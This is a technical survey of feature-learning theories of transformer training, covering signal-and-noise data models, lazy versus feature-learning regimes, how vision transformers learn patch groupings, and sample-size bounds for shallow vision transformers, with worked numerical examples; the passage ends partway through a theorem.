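# Feature-learning theories of how transformers are trained: what they explain and what they assume

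## What a feature-learning analysis of a transformer does

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and mixes them through an operation called attention. In a language model, each token represents a piece of text. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a token. The network's weights determine what it computes. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. This method repeatedly calculates how the average error on a set of examples (the training loss) would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

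Anyone who runs this procedure can record every weight at every step, but predicting the outcome is still very hard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such predictions are within reach. It attributes the difficulty to the large number of weights, their nonlinear effects on one another, and the lack of a simple description of real data.

In a feature-learning analysis, theorists study a transformer with a single attention layer, trained on data from an invented distribution that is simple enough to calculate with. "Feature learning" here means training in which the weights move far enough from their starting values to align with particular directions in the data. Theorists follow the training dynamics, the path of the weights from start to finish, and prove which patterns the weights pick up, how fast the training loss falls, and whether the trained network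 performs well on new examples. The theorems apply only to this toy model, so experiments are needed to show whether a real transformer behaves the same way.

### A transformer small enough to follow by hand

A typical model comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*. An input $X$ is a stack of $M$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_M$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and the output is a single number whose sign is the predicted label:

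$$f(X)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\right)X\,W_V\,w_O$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ turns token $x_l$ into a query $q_l=x_l^\top W_Q$, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns token $x_a$ into a key $k_a=x_a^\top W_K$. The inner product of $q_l$ and $k_a$ scores how much token $l$ attends to token $a$. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so each token's attention weights add up to 1. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what each token passes on, and the linear head $w_O$ converts that into a number. Jiang and colleagues train the three matrices and hold the head fixed. They leave out most of a working transformer, including additional layers and parallel attention heads.

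Take three tokens with three coordinates each, and let every matrix have just one column: $W_Q=(0.5,\,1,\,0)$, $W_K=(0.5,\,0,\,-1)$, $W_V=(0.5,\,-1,\,0)$, with $w_O=2$.

| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value times head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| $x_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Token 1 has query 1, so its scores for the three tokens are 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Token 2 has the same query and therefore the same weights. Token 3 has query 0, so its scores are all equal and each weight is one third. Each token's output is the sum of the values in the last column of the table, multiplied by these weights. Tokens 1 and 2 each produce 0.665 × 2 − 0.245 × 2 ≈ 0.84, and token 3 produces 0. The average over the three is about 0.56, so the network predicts the label +1.

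### Signal and noise

The data in these theories are artificial too. In the general form of the model, each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and one of its tokens carries the signal, a fixed vector $\mu$ that reveals the label. Every other token is noise, usually a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each coordinate, at right angles to the signal. A noise token holds no information about the label. Since a Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates has a length close to $\sigma_p\sqrt d$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

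$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}$$

The data model varies between papers. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses two patches per example, one equal to $y\mu$ and one pure noise. Jiang and colleagues allow $M$ tokens and give each of the two labels its own signal vector, at right angles to the other.

The data model is based on a property of images, which is that only a few patches of a picture bear on what it shows. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car, where the patch with the wheel is signal and the background is noise. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels splits into 256 patches of 48 numbers each (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020, *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation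 in Deep Learning*). The model is a crude imitation of photographs, because it represents every wheel as the same vector, up to a sign, and treats the road under the car as unrelated to the car.

This crude setup cleanly separates two ways of fitting the training set. A network can learn $\mu$, which also works on new examples, or it can use each training example's own noise token to identify the example and attach the right label, which is called noise memorisation. Cao and colleagues observe that when $d$ is larger than the number of training examples $n$, a classifier that looks only at the noise can fit the training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new examples. Much of the theory concerns the competition between learning $\mu$ and memorising noise, which a later section covers.

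### Replacing the weights by a few inner products

The main technique is to track the inner products of each weight matrix with the signal and with each noise token, instead of tracking every entry of the matrix. This is enough because the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix that multiplies tokens is a sum of terms, each with one of those tokens as a factor. Gradient descent can therefore change the weights only along the signal and the noise tokens in the training set. In every other direction, the weights keep their random initial values.

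In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues used 16 tokens per example, 1,024 coordinates per token and at most 20 training examples. The value matrix $W_V$ has 1,024 × 512 entries, more than half a million, but it affects the model's output on the training set only through the numbers $v_a=x_a^\top W_V w_O$, one for each distinct token. With two signals and at most 20 × 15 noise tokens, there are at most 302 of these numbers.

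One gradient step shows why these numbers suffice. Consider a single training example with the usual logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. Write $s_{la}$ for the attention that token $l$ gives to token $a$, and $\bar s_a$ for the average attention on token $a$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the values by

$$\Delta v_b=\eta\,g\,y\,\|w_O\|^2\sum_a \bar s_a\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle,\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

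The factor $g$ is one half when the output is zero and shrinks as the network grows confident in the right answer. If the tokens are at right angles to each other, only the term $a=b$ survives, and each value grows in proportion to the attention on its token and to the token's squared length. The queries change by

$$\Delta q_l=\frac{\eta\,g\,y}{M}\,\|x_l\|^2\sum_a s_{la}\,(v_a-\bar v_l)\,k_a,\qquad \bar v_l=\sum_a s_{la}v_a$$

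and the keys obey a mirror-image formula with queries on the right.

The right-hand sides contain only the attention, which depends only on the queries and keys; the values; and the lengths and overlaps of the tokens, which never change. The next step can therefore be computed from the updated numbers without going back to the weight matrices, and in that sense the system is closed. The same approach works when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have more than one column, but the queries and keys are then vectors, and the tracked quantities must also include the inner products of queries with queries and of keys with keys. It also works with more training examples, by averaging over them.

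In the three-token example, suppose the true label is +1, $x_1$ is the signal and the learning rate is 0.1. Then $g\approx0.36$. After one step, the signal's value rises from 2 to 2.32, while the noise values move only from −2 to −1.96 and from 0 to 0.02. The signal gains most because its token vector is longer and already has the most attention. Its value is also above the average $\bar v_1=0.84$, so the query and key updates raise its score, which increases the signal token's attention to itself from 0.665 to 0.696. The output rises from 0.56 to 0.82.

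In high dimension, the general case is nearly as simple. Noise tokens from different examples are almost, but never exactly, at right angles, because the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically around $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 with 1,024 coordinates. Cao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for all pairs at once and treat the leftover overlaps as small errors. The method uses the same geometry to analyse test performance. The noise token in a new example is almost at right angles to everything the network has memorised, so the prediction depends mostly on how well the weights have learned the signal.

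Cao and colleagues refined the bookkeeping. Instead of raw inner products they track coefficients. For a convolutional network, where each filter is a single vector $w$ that slides over the patches, they write the filter after $t$ steps as

$$w^{(t)}=w^{(0)}\pm\gamma^{(t)}\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^{(t)}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise patch of example $i$ and the sign depends on which label the filter votes for. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures signal learning and the $\rho_i$ measure noise memorisation. All of them start at zero. Each then moves in one direction only: $\gamma$ can never fall, and each $\rho_i$ either only rises or only falls, depending on the label. Raw inner products do not have this property, because the small overlaps between noise patches jostle them back and forth, and proofs are much easier when nothing turns around.

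The factor $g$ still couples all the coefficients, because it depends on the network's whole output. Cao and colleagues handle this by splitting training into two stages. In the first, all outputs are close to zero, so $g$ stays within constant bounds for every example and the coefficients grow almost independently. By the time this approximation fails, either the signal coefficients or the noise coefficients are much larger than the other. For the second stage, they prove that this gap persists while the loss goes to zero.

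### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can also fit its training set while its weights hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training. Replace the network $h(w)$ by its straight-line approximation around the starting weights $w_0$,

$$\bar h(w)=h(w_0)+Dh(w_0)(w-w_0)$$

where $Dh(w_0)$ is the derivative at the start. Any network follows this approximation for the first few steps. In the lazy regime it does so until training ends. The random starting weights then supply a fixed menu of features, and training only chooses how to combine them. The literature also calls this the kernel or NTK regime, after the neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure between inputs that governs the linear model.

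The size of the initial weights largely determines the training regime, as a model with two weights shows. Let the output be $ab-a_0b_0$, which is zero at the start, let the target be 1, and start both weights at the same value. If they start at 10, each needs to reach only about 10.05. The slope of the output with respect to $a$ is $b$, which changes by only half a percent, so the model is practically linear throughout training. If they start at 0.1, each has to reach about 1.005, so the slope grows tenfold, and each weight's growth speeds up the other's. In a model with many such pairs, each tied to a different direction in the data, small initial weights let the most useful direction grow much faster than the rest, while large ones leave the random initial pattern more or less in place.

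Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that if the output is zero at the start and is multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$, the weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$ over any fixed stretch of training. For networks in which scaling all weights by $\lambda$ scales the output by $\lambda^q$, larger initial weights have exactly the same effect as a larger $\alpha$. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) works out the whole transition for a family of simple linear networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces a small experiment from Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to copy one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons being copied. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, though the loss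 still drops.

Changing the output scale controls feature learning less cleanly in transformers, partly because softmax attention does not scale as a simple power of its weights. Adaptive optimisers, which set the size of each weight's step from its past gradients, also complicate the comparison. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that with these optimisers on modular addition, adjusting the learning rate along with the output scale, as Chizat and colleagues did, no longer gives comparable updates.

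For training from scratch on images, the evidence is against the lazy regime as a fair picture of real networks. Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks got worse as they became lazy. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a more specific test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. They averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks and trained a new network to imitate the average. With ordinary networks of one type, accuracy rose from 95.2% for a single model to 96.3% for the average, and the imitator kept most of the gain at 96.2%. With linearised networks, the average also beat the best single model, 73.3% against 69.2%, but the imitator reached only 68.8%. A network with fixed features apparently cannot acquire the features of the networks it is trained to imitate.

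*Understanding Training and Adaptation in Feature Learning* (Shi, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. It argues that a method with fixed features needs exponentially many of them to cover a high-dimensional input space, whereas a small network can find the few patterns that matter within a few gradient steps. Shi also shows that this advantage disappears when the inputs have no structure to find, which partly explains why researchers put so much work into the data models in these theories. Lazy training may still describe some of practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, is close to linear.

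"Feature learning" has a second technical meaning. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) uses the term for any infinite-width limit in which the network's internal representation of an input changes during training. The transformer analyses keep the width finite and use a stricter definition, which requires the weights to align with a direction one can name in advance.

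### From convolutional networks to transformers

The method began with Allen-Zhu and Li's attempt to explain why averaging ten networks that differ only in their random initialization gives better results than any one of them alone. They modelled each input as a set of patches and gave each class two features, such as a car's wheels and headlights. In their simplest illustration, 80% of examples show both features and the rest show only one. A two-layer convolutional network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples correctly. Those examples then stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other feature from, so it memorises them through their noise. It ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. Which feature a network learns depends on its initial weights, so an average over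 several networks uses both features.

Cao and colleagues simplified this to one signal patch and one noise patch and added the decomposition above, with a smoothed activation function. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to the ordinary ReLU, which passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones, and to training sets with some wrong labels. Work on transformers began in 2022, when Samy Jelassi and colleagues studied a simplified vision transformer on spatially structured data. In 2023, Hongkang Li and colleagues analysed a shallow vision transformer on tokens much like those described here. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both analysed transformers with softmax attention and separate query and key matrices.

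Attention makes the problem harder in two ways. First, a transformer has three matrices whose updates depend on each other, whereas a convolutional filter is one vector whose inner product with a patch is one number. In the formulas above, the value update contains the attention, and the query update contains both the values and the keys. Second, this dependence creates a feedback loop. If the values favour the signal, attention moves towards it, and more attention makes the signal's value grow faster. If the random initialization happens to favour a noise token, the same loop can amplify the noise instead. A proof has to show that training favours the signal before this feedback becomes strong.

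The softmax also complicates the analysis. Each token's attention must sum to 1, so raising one score lowers the attention on every other token, and no coefficient evolves independently of the others. Jiang and colleagues handle this using only two facts about the softmax's table of derivatives, that its diagonal entries are positive and the others negative, and that every row sums to zero. These facts imply that once the signal's value is far enough above the noise values, the signal token's query moves towards the signal's key and away from the noise keys.

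Many authors avoid the difficulty by changing the model. The most common shortcut replaces $W_QW_K^\top$ with a single trainable matrix $W$, called a merged key-query matrix, which removes one of the couplings. With separate matrices, the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so attention learns slowly when both start small and not at all when both start at zero, whereas a merged matrix can start learning immediately. Li and colleagues call merging the matrices unrealistic in practice. Other authors start the query and key matrices at the identity or drop the softmax. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) computes attention scores from the tokens' positions and ignores their content. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (2026) keeps the content and follows a query's updates as it learns to pick out a few signal-bearing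 tokens among many noisy ones. The query converges to the signal direction with probability one, up to a sign, driven by the same loop between alignment and attention.

Researchers have not agreed on how to separate the parts of a transformer for analysis. In ordinary feedforward networks, a useful simplification is to take one gradient step on the first layer, which is often enough to reveal the features, and then train only the output layer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) tests the transformer equivalent, taking one step on the attention weights and then training the output layer, and finds that it does not work for the sequence task in the paper.

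## How a vision transformer learns which patches belong together

A convolutional network has neighbourhoods built in, because each filter covers a small window of adjacent pixels, whereas attention in a vision transformer compares every patch with every other patch. Shuffling the patches only shuffles attention's outputs in the same way, so information about the layout has to come from the patches' content or from positional encodings. In the original design, these encodings are trainable vectors $p_1,\dots,p_D$, one for each position, which start out random and which the network adds to the patches. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, neighbouring positions have similar vectors, although the loss has no term that directly measures this similarity.

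In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) construct a classification task that a transformer can solve with or without using information about which patches belong together, and prove that gradient descent finds the solution that uses it.

### The task on sixteen patches

The task divides the $D$ positions of an image into groups of $C$ patches, in the same way for every image. In Jelassi and colleagues' example, a grid of 16 patches splits into four corner blocks: {1, 2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 7, 8}, {9, 10, 13, 14} and {11, 12, 15, 16}. The theorems apply equally to groups whose patches are scattered across the image.

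Each image has a label $y=\pm1$ and one randomly chosen group of patches, called the signal group. Every patch in this group contains $y w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Every other patch contains $w^*$ with probability $q/2$, $-w^*$ with probability $q/2$, and neither with probability $1-q$. All patches also contain Gaussian noise at right angles to $w^*$. The spurious copies of the signal in the background, often with the wrong sign, make the task harder than in the previous section's data model, where the noise tokens had no component along the signal.

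An image with label +1 might look like this, with each number giving the multiple of $w^*$ in that patch:

$$\begin{array}{cc|cc}0&-1&+1&+1\\-1&0&+1&+1\\\hline-1&0&0&-1\\0&+1&-1&-1\end{array}$$

The signal group is at the top right. The totals for the four groups are −2, +4, 0 and −3. The correct rule ignores any group whose total is below $0.9C=3.6$ in absolute value, which leaves only the +4. Adding up the whole image gives −1, which is the wrong answer.

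Jelassi and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Any generalised linear model, which applies a function to a weighted sum over all patches, misclassifies at least one image in eight. The idea of the proof is easiest to see when all positions have equal weight. The image above has spurious features that add up to −5, which gives it a total of −1. An image with label −1 and spurious features that add up to +3 has the same total, so the model must give both images the same answer and get one wrong. In the regime of the theorem, spurious features far outnumber genuine ones, and these two kinds of image are almost equally common. A model therefore needs some information about the groups.

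### Positional attention and patch association

In an ordinary vision transformer, the attention scores depend on the sum of patch and encoding, which mixes content with position. Jelassi and colleagues separate the two. In what they call positional attention, the scores depend on the encodings alone, so the attention map is the same for every image, and content enters only through the values. They also fix the query and key matrices at the identity, which makes the score between positions $i$ and $j$ equal to $A_{ij}=\langle p_i,p_j\rangle$, and they reduce the value matrix to one vector $v$. The model is

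$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma\Big(D\sum_{j=1}^{D}S_{ij}\,\langle v,X_j\rangle\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=x^p+\nu x$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the softmax of row $i$ of $A$, $p\ge3$ is odd and $\nu$ is tiny. Training adjusts $v$ and the off-diagonal entries of $A$ directly, instead of the encodings behind them.

The goal is to prove patch association, which holds if, for every position, the $C$ highest scores belong to exactly the positions in its own group. For patch 1 in the example, the four highest scores must belong to patches 1, 2, 5 and 6.

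To see why this helps, let $v=w^*$ and $p=3$, and ignore the noise, the factor $D$ and the linear term. If each patch spreads its attention evenly over its own group, the patches in the four groups receive −0.5, 1, 0 and −0.75. Cubing gives about −0.13, 1, 0 and −0.42, which shrinks the values from groups whose features disagree or are missing. With four patches per group, the output is about +1.8, which is correct. If each patch instead spreads its attention evenly over the whole image, all 16 receive −1/16 and the output is negative.

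A transformer can also classify correctly without learning patch association. Jelassi and colleagues construct one in which each group attends mainly to the *next* group, and the last group attends to the first. It computes the same four numbers in a different order, so their sum is the same and it classifies new images almost perfectly, but none of a patch's top scores are with patches in its own group. This solution is possible when $A$ is freely trainable, but not when the scores must be inner products of encodings, because those are always symmetric and the scores here are not.

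### Why gradient descent finds the groups

Jelassi and colleagues first analyse gradient descent on the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution. They initialise $v$ exactly along $w^*$, which no real algorithm could do, and set all off-diagonal scores to zero. They prove that the trained model learns patch association and that its test error tends to zero as the dimension grows.

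The proof relies on symmetry. Renaming the groups, or the patches within a group, leaves the data distribution unchanged. If the initial scores have the same symmetry, the gradient is the same for any two pairs of patches that a renaming can exchange. The matrix $A$ therefore contains only three values throughout training: a fixed $\beta$ on the diagonal, $\gamma$ for two patches in the same group, and $\rho$ for two patches in different groups. In the 16-patch example, the 256 scores consist of 16 copies of $\beta$, 48 of $\gamma$ and 192 of $\rho$. The value vector stays along the signal, $v=\alpha w^*$, so three changing numbers, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$, describe the whole training path.

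The same symmetry explains why training never reaches the next-group solution. A patch in the first group would need a higher score for the second group than for the third, but both scores equal $\rho$ at every step.

The within-group score then grows according to

$$\gamma^{(t+1)}=\gamma^{(t)}+\eta\,c\,\alpha^{p}\,\Gamma\,G^{\,p-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c$ is a factor that grows only logarithmically with the dimension, $\Gamma$ is the attention on one other patch of the same group, and $G$ is $D$ times the total attention on the group. The change in $\rho$ has a much smaller bound. A larger $\gamma$ raises both $\Gamma$ and $G$, so the growth accelerates.

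The proof follows training through three stages:

1. The value coefficient $\alpha$ grows while attention hardly changes. The model is then close to a generalised linear one, so it cannot yet classify well.
2. The loss stays high because spurious features outnumber genuine ones, and the gradient now mainly increases $\gamma$. Attention shifts towards each patch's own group.
3. Once the contribution of the signal group outweighs that of the rest, $\alpha$ grows again and the loss falls towards zero.

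Without the fixed diagonal $\beta$, the attention scores would never change. If $\beta$ were zero, every patch would start with the same uniform attention and receive the same average. By symmetry, the expected gradient would be equal for all scores in a row, and since the softmax gradients in a row sum to zero, each would be zero. A positive $\beta$ makes each patch attend slightly more to itself, so its output reflects its own content, and training can raise its scores for patches whose content tends to agree with it. Assuming a positive $\beta$ is reasonable because a random encoding in high dimension has a much larger inner product with itself than with any other.

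Training on a finite set breaks the exact symmetry because every sample has accidental patterns. For this case, Jelassi and colleagues start $v$ and the off-diagonal scores at small random values and show that the weights stay close to the idealised path. The same conclusions hold if the number of training examples is a sufficiently large polynomial in the dimension. They do not give the polynomial's degree, so the theorem does not establish whether a realistic data set would be large enough.

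### Reusing the groups on a new task

Suppose a second task has the same groups but a different feature $\tilde w^*$. Jelassi and colleagues freeze the attention scores learned on the first task and train only the value vector. They prove that a fixed power of $\log D$ examples is then enough for a test error close to zero. An algorithm that isn't given the groups needs at least some fixed power of $D$ examples, which is far more when $D$ is large.

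This offers a reason why pretrained vision transformers adapt well to new tasks. In this setting, the benefit comes from the layout the tasks share, even when their visual features are completely different. The usual explanation is that the tasks share visual features. The theorem requires the layout to be identical in both tasks, which is a strong condition for photographs.

### Experiments on real images

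Jelassi and colleagues tested whether real vision transformers depend on which pixels are adjacent by scrambling CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in 100 classes. They cut each image into squares of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and rearranged the squares, using the same permutation for every image. They trained a vision transformer with 2 × 2 pixel patches and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The convolutional networks had low accuracy when the squares were small and improved as the squares grew, while the transformer's accuracy was the same at every size.

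That last result follows almost directly from the architecture, since a fixed rearrangement of whole patches only renames the positions. After training on images scrambled in 2 × 2 squares, the similarities between the learned encodings looked random, but the familiar local pattern reappeared when Jelassi and colleagues undid the permutation. The encodings reflected the statistics of the images rather than the positions of the squares on the grid.

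Jelassi and colleagues also compared positional attention with ordinary attention in full-sized networks, to measure how much accuracy the simplification loses. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 68.9% test accuracy with positional attention and 71.9% with ordinary attention. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they give the results only as bar charts. The axes span roughly 90–91%, 67.5–68.5% and 97–99%, which suggests gaps of a point or two at most. An attention map that ignores the image is evidently enough for most of the accuracy, but the three-point loss on ImageNet is large enough that content-based attention may also matter.

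### The Gaussian counterexample

Jelassi and colleagues found in one experiment that patch association can fail even when the label depends on the groups. They drew every patch independently from a standard Gaussian and labelled each image with a small convolutional network that applies the same function to each group and adds the results. A one-layer vision transformer reached a low test error within about 1,000 gradient steps, but the similarities between its encodings looked random and were unrelated to the groups.

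Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the data. When all patches are independent, those in the same group have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the rest. In the theorem, however, all patches of the signal group carry the same feature with the same sign, so the guarantee depends on correlations within the images as well as on the labelling rule. They leave open which distributions lead a transformer to learn the groups. The experiment also shows that a network's accuracy is weak evidence of whether it has learned the structure behind the labels.

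A transformer can still learn structure from Gaussian inputs in some tasks. Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025), in *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, also use independent Gaussian tokens, but let the label depend on a single token that is in the same position in every example. They prove that a one-layer transformer trained on the population loss from zero initialisation learns to place nearly all its attention on that token. This is compatible with the counterexample because attending to the right position in this task directly removes irrelevant input, whereas in the counterexample every group contributes to the label, so no position can be discarded.

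### When the groups change from image to image

Positional attention can only represent one grouping of patches, because its map is the same for every image. *How Transformers Learn Diverse Attention Correlations in Masked Vision Pretraining*, an early version of a paper by Yu Huang, Zixin Wen and colleagues, gives the example of a cube-shaped building and a bird in the woods, which need different attention patterns. The current version, *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024), analyses a transformer whose attention depends on both content and position.

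The training task is masked image modelling, which hides a random subset of patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest, without labels. The images come from several clusters, each of which divides the patch positions into areas in its own way. All patches in an area show the same feature at the same strength. One "global" area, such as the main object, is much larger than the "local" ones. To reconstruct a hidden patch, the network should attend to the visible patches in the same area, but which patches those are depends on the cluster.

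Huang and colleagues merge the key and query matrices into one matrix $Q$, fix the value matrix at the identity, and give each position $a$ a fixed encoding $e_a$ at right angles to all other encodings and features. A hidden patch is blank, so its query contains only its encoding. When hidden patch $a$ attends to a visible patch $b$ that shows feature $u$ at strength $z$, the score is

$$z\,e_a^\top Q\,u\;+\;e_a^\top Q\,e_b$$

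The first term links a position to a feature and the second links two positions. Patch association, as Jelassi and colleagues define it, corresponds to a large second term. That would be a problem here because it would also draw attention to hidden patches, which contain nothing to copy, and because two positions that share an area in one cluster may belong to different areas in another.

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the population loss, starting from $Q=0$, makes the first term large for the right features and leaves the second close to zero. By the end of training, a hidden patch places almost all its attention on the visible patches of its own area, whether that area is global or local. Every visible patch in an area contributes to the gradient for the link between a position and that area's feature, while only one patch contributes to the gradient for the link between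 two positions. Links between two positions therefore grow more slowly, by a factor of roughly the number of visible patches in the area.

When the local area is small, the network may have to learn to ignore the global feature before it can learn to find the local one. Suppose an image has 10,000 patches, with a global area of 1,000 and a local area of 10, and masking is ignored. Attention starts uniform, so a hidden patch in the local area places 0.1 of its attention on the global area and 0.001 on its own. The gradient that weakens the link to the global feature is roughly the square of the first number, 0.01, while the gradient that strengthens the link to the patch's own feature is roughly 0.001. The first gradient is larger, so the global link weakens before the local link grows. With a global area of 200 patches, the first gradient would be only 0.0004, and the local link would grow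 from the start.

Which patches attend to each other also depends on the training objective. Huang and colleagues apply a similar analysis to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. They prove that every patch learns to attend to the global area. Matching the two copies requires only one feature that both contain, and the global area provides it most easily because it is the largest.

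Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in four pretrained vision transformers. Using 152 images, they measured how much the attended locations differ between patches in each model's last layer. Attention varied more in the model trained by masked reconstruction than in two models trained by other self-supervised methods and one trained on labels. This supports the predicted patterns but not the predicted training path, because they measured finished models.

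Huang and colleagues hold the encodings fixed, so they explain how attention becomes local but not how learned encodings come to resemble those of their neighbours, which was part of the original puzzle. Their objection that position links attract attention to blank patches applies only to masked training, but their other objection, about changing groups, applies to classification as well.

### Position and content in trained networks

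More recent experiments suggest that trained vision transformers get spatial information from both patch content and positional encodings. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained networks of about 22 million parameters on 100 ImageNet classes and measured whether nearby patches had similar internal representations. Networks without positional encodings still developed this similarity, but it vanished when Mannes shuffled the patches at test time, so it must have come from the content. In networks with encodings, much of the similarity survived the shuffle. When Mannes shuffled the patches in a new random order at every training step, the encodings no longer helped. Together with the results on scrambled CIFAR-100 images, this indicates that a transformer can learn any arrangement of positions that stays the same throughout training.

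Some current models have no learned position vectors to inspect. DINOv3, a widely used family of vision transformers, uses rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the relative positions of patches, as *Active Vision Transformers* (2026) describes. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) removes positional encodings from DINOv3-type networks and adds a training task, predicting each patch's coordinates from its final representation. In matched comparisons where all networks were trained from scratch, these networks outperformed those with any of the four standard kinds of positional encoding tested. The original puzzle changes for these networks because their loss explicitly rewards spatial structure.

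## How many images a shallow vision transformer needs

The theorem on patch association guarantees success when the number of training images is a large enough polynomial in the dimension, but it does not specify the polynomial's degree. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove an explicit bound, in which the number of images that suffices grows roughly as the inverse square of the fraction of patches relevant to the label. They train separate query, key and value matrices and use the ordinary ReLU instead of a polynomial activation. But their attention ignores position, and they start training from weights that already separate the patterns in the data.

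### Labels by majority vote

Each image consists of $L$ tokens of length 1, and each token is a noisy copy of one of $M$ fixed patterns $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$. A token lies within a distance $\tau$ of its pattern, and $\tau$ is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between two patterns. Only $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ affect the label, which is +1 if more tokens are copies of $\mu_1$ than of $\mu_2$, and −1 if fewer are. Li and colleagues call copies of the more common of these two patterns label-relevant tokens, and copies of the other confusion tokens. On average, they make up fractions $\alpha_*$ and $\alpha_\#$ of an image, respectively.

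Suppose $\mu_1$ is a wheel and $\mu_2$ is a wing. An image of 100 patches, with 30 showing wheels, 10 showing wings and 60 showing road and sky, has the label "car". If all images had these proportions, with the wheel and wing counts swapped for aeroplanes, $\alpha_*$ would be 0.3 and $\alpha_\#$ would be 0.1.

Road and sky are neutral patterns that recur in images of both classes. Unlike Gaussian noise tokens drawn afresh for each image, they contain almost nothing that identifies a single image, so the network hardly memorises noise.

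The network has one self-attention layer followed by a two-layer perceptron. With the tokens as the columns of $X$, its output is

$$F(X)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_l^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_OW_VX\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top W_K^\top W_Qx_l)\right)$$

The matrix $W_O$ holds the weights of $m$ hidden neurons and starts with random values. The output weights $a_l$ are random signs divided by $\sqrt m$ and stay fixed. Li and colleagues train the other four matrices by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of images. They use the hinge loss $\max(1-yF,0)$, which is zero when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

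### The theorem

Besides the token noise $\tau$, the theorem involves two measures of how far the starting weights are from an ideal: $\sigma$ for the values and $\delta$ for the queries and keys. The first condition is that label-relevant tokens sufficiently outnumber confusion tokens:

$$\alpha_*\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha_\#}{\varepsilon_S\,e^{-(\delta+\tau)}\,(1-\sigma-\tau)},\qquad 0<\varepsilon_S<\tfrac12$$

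If the hidden layer is also wide enough, with $m$ at least of order $M^2\log N$, the trained network has zero loss on the whole data distribution with probability at least 0.99. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the required number of images $N$ and of training steps $T$ are

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\big(\alpha_*-c\,(\sigma+\tau)\big)^2},\qquad T=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\big(1-\varepsilon-(\sigma+\tau)M/\pi\big)\,\eta\,\alpha_*}\right)$$

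where $C$ and $c$ are unspecified constants and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that a wider hidden layer makes smaller.

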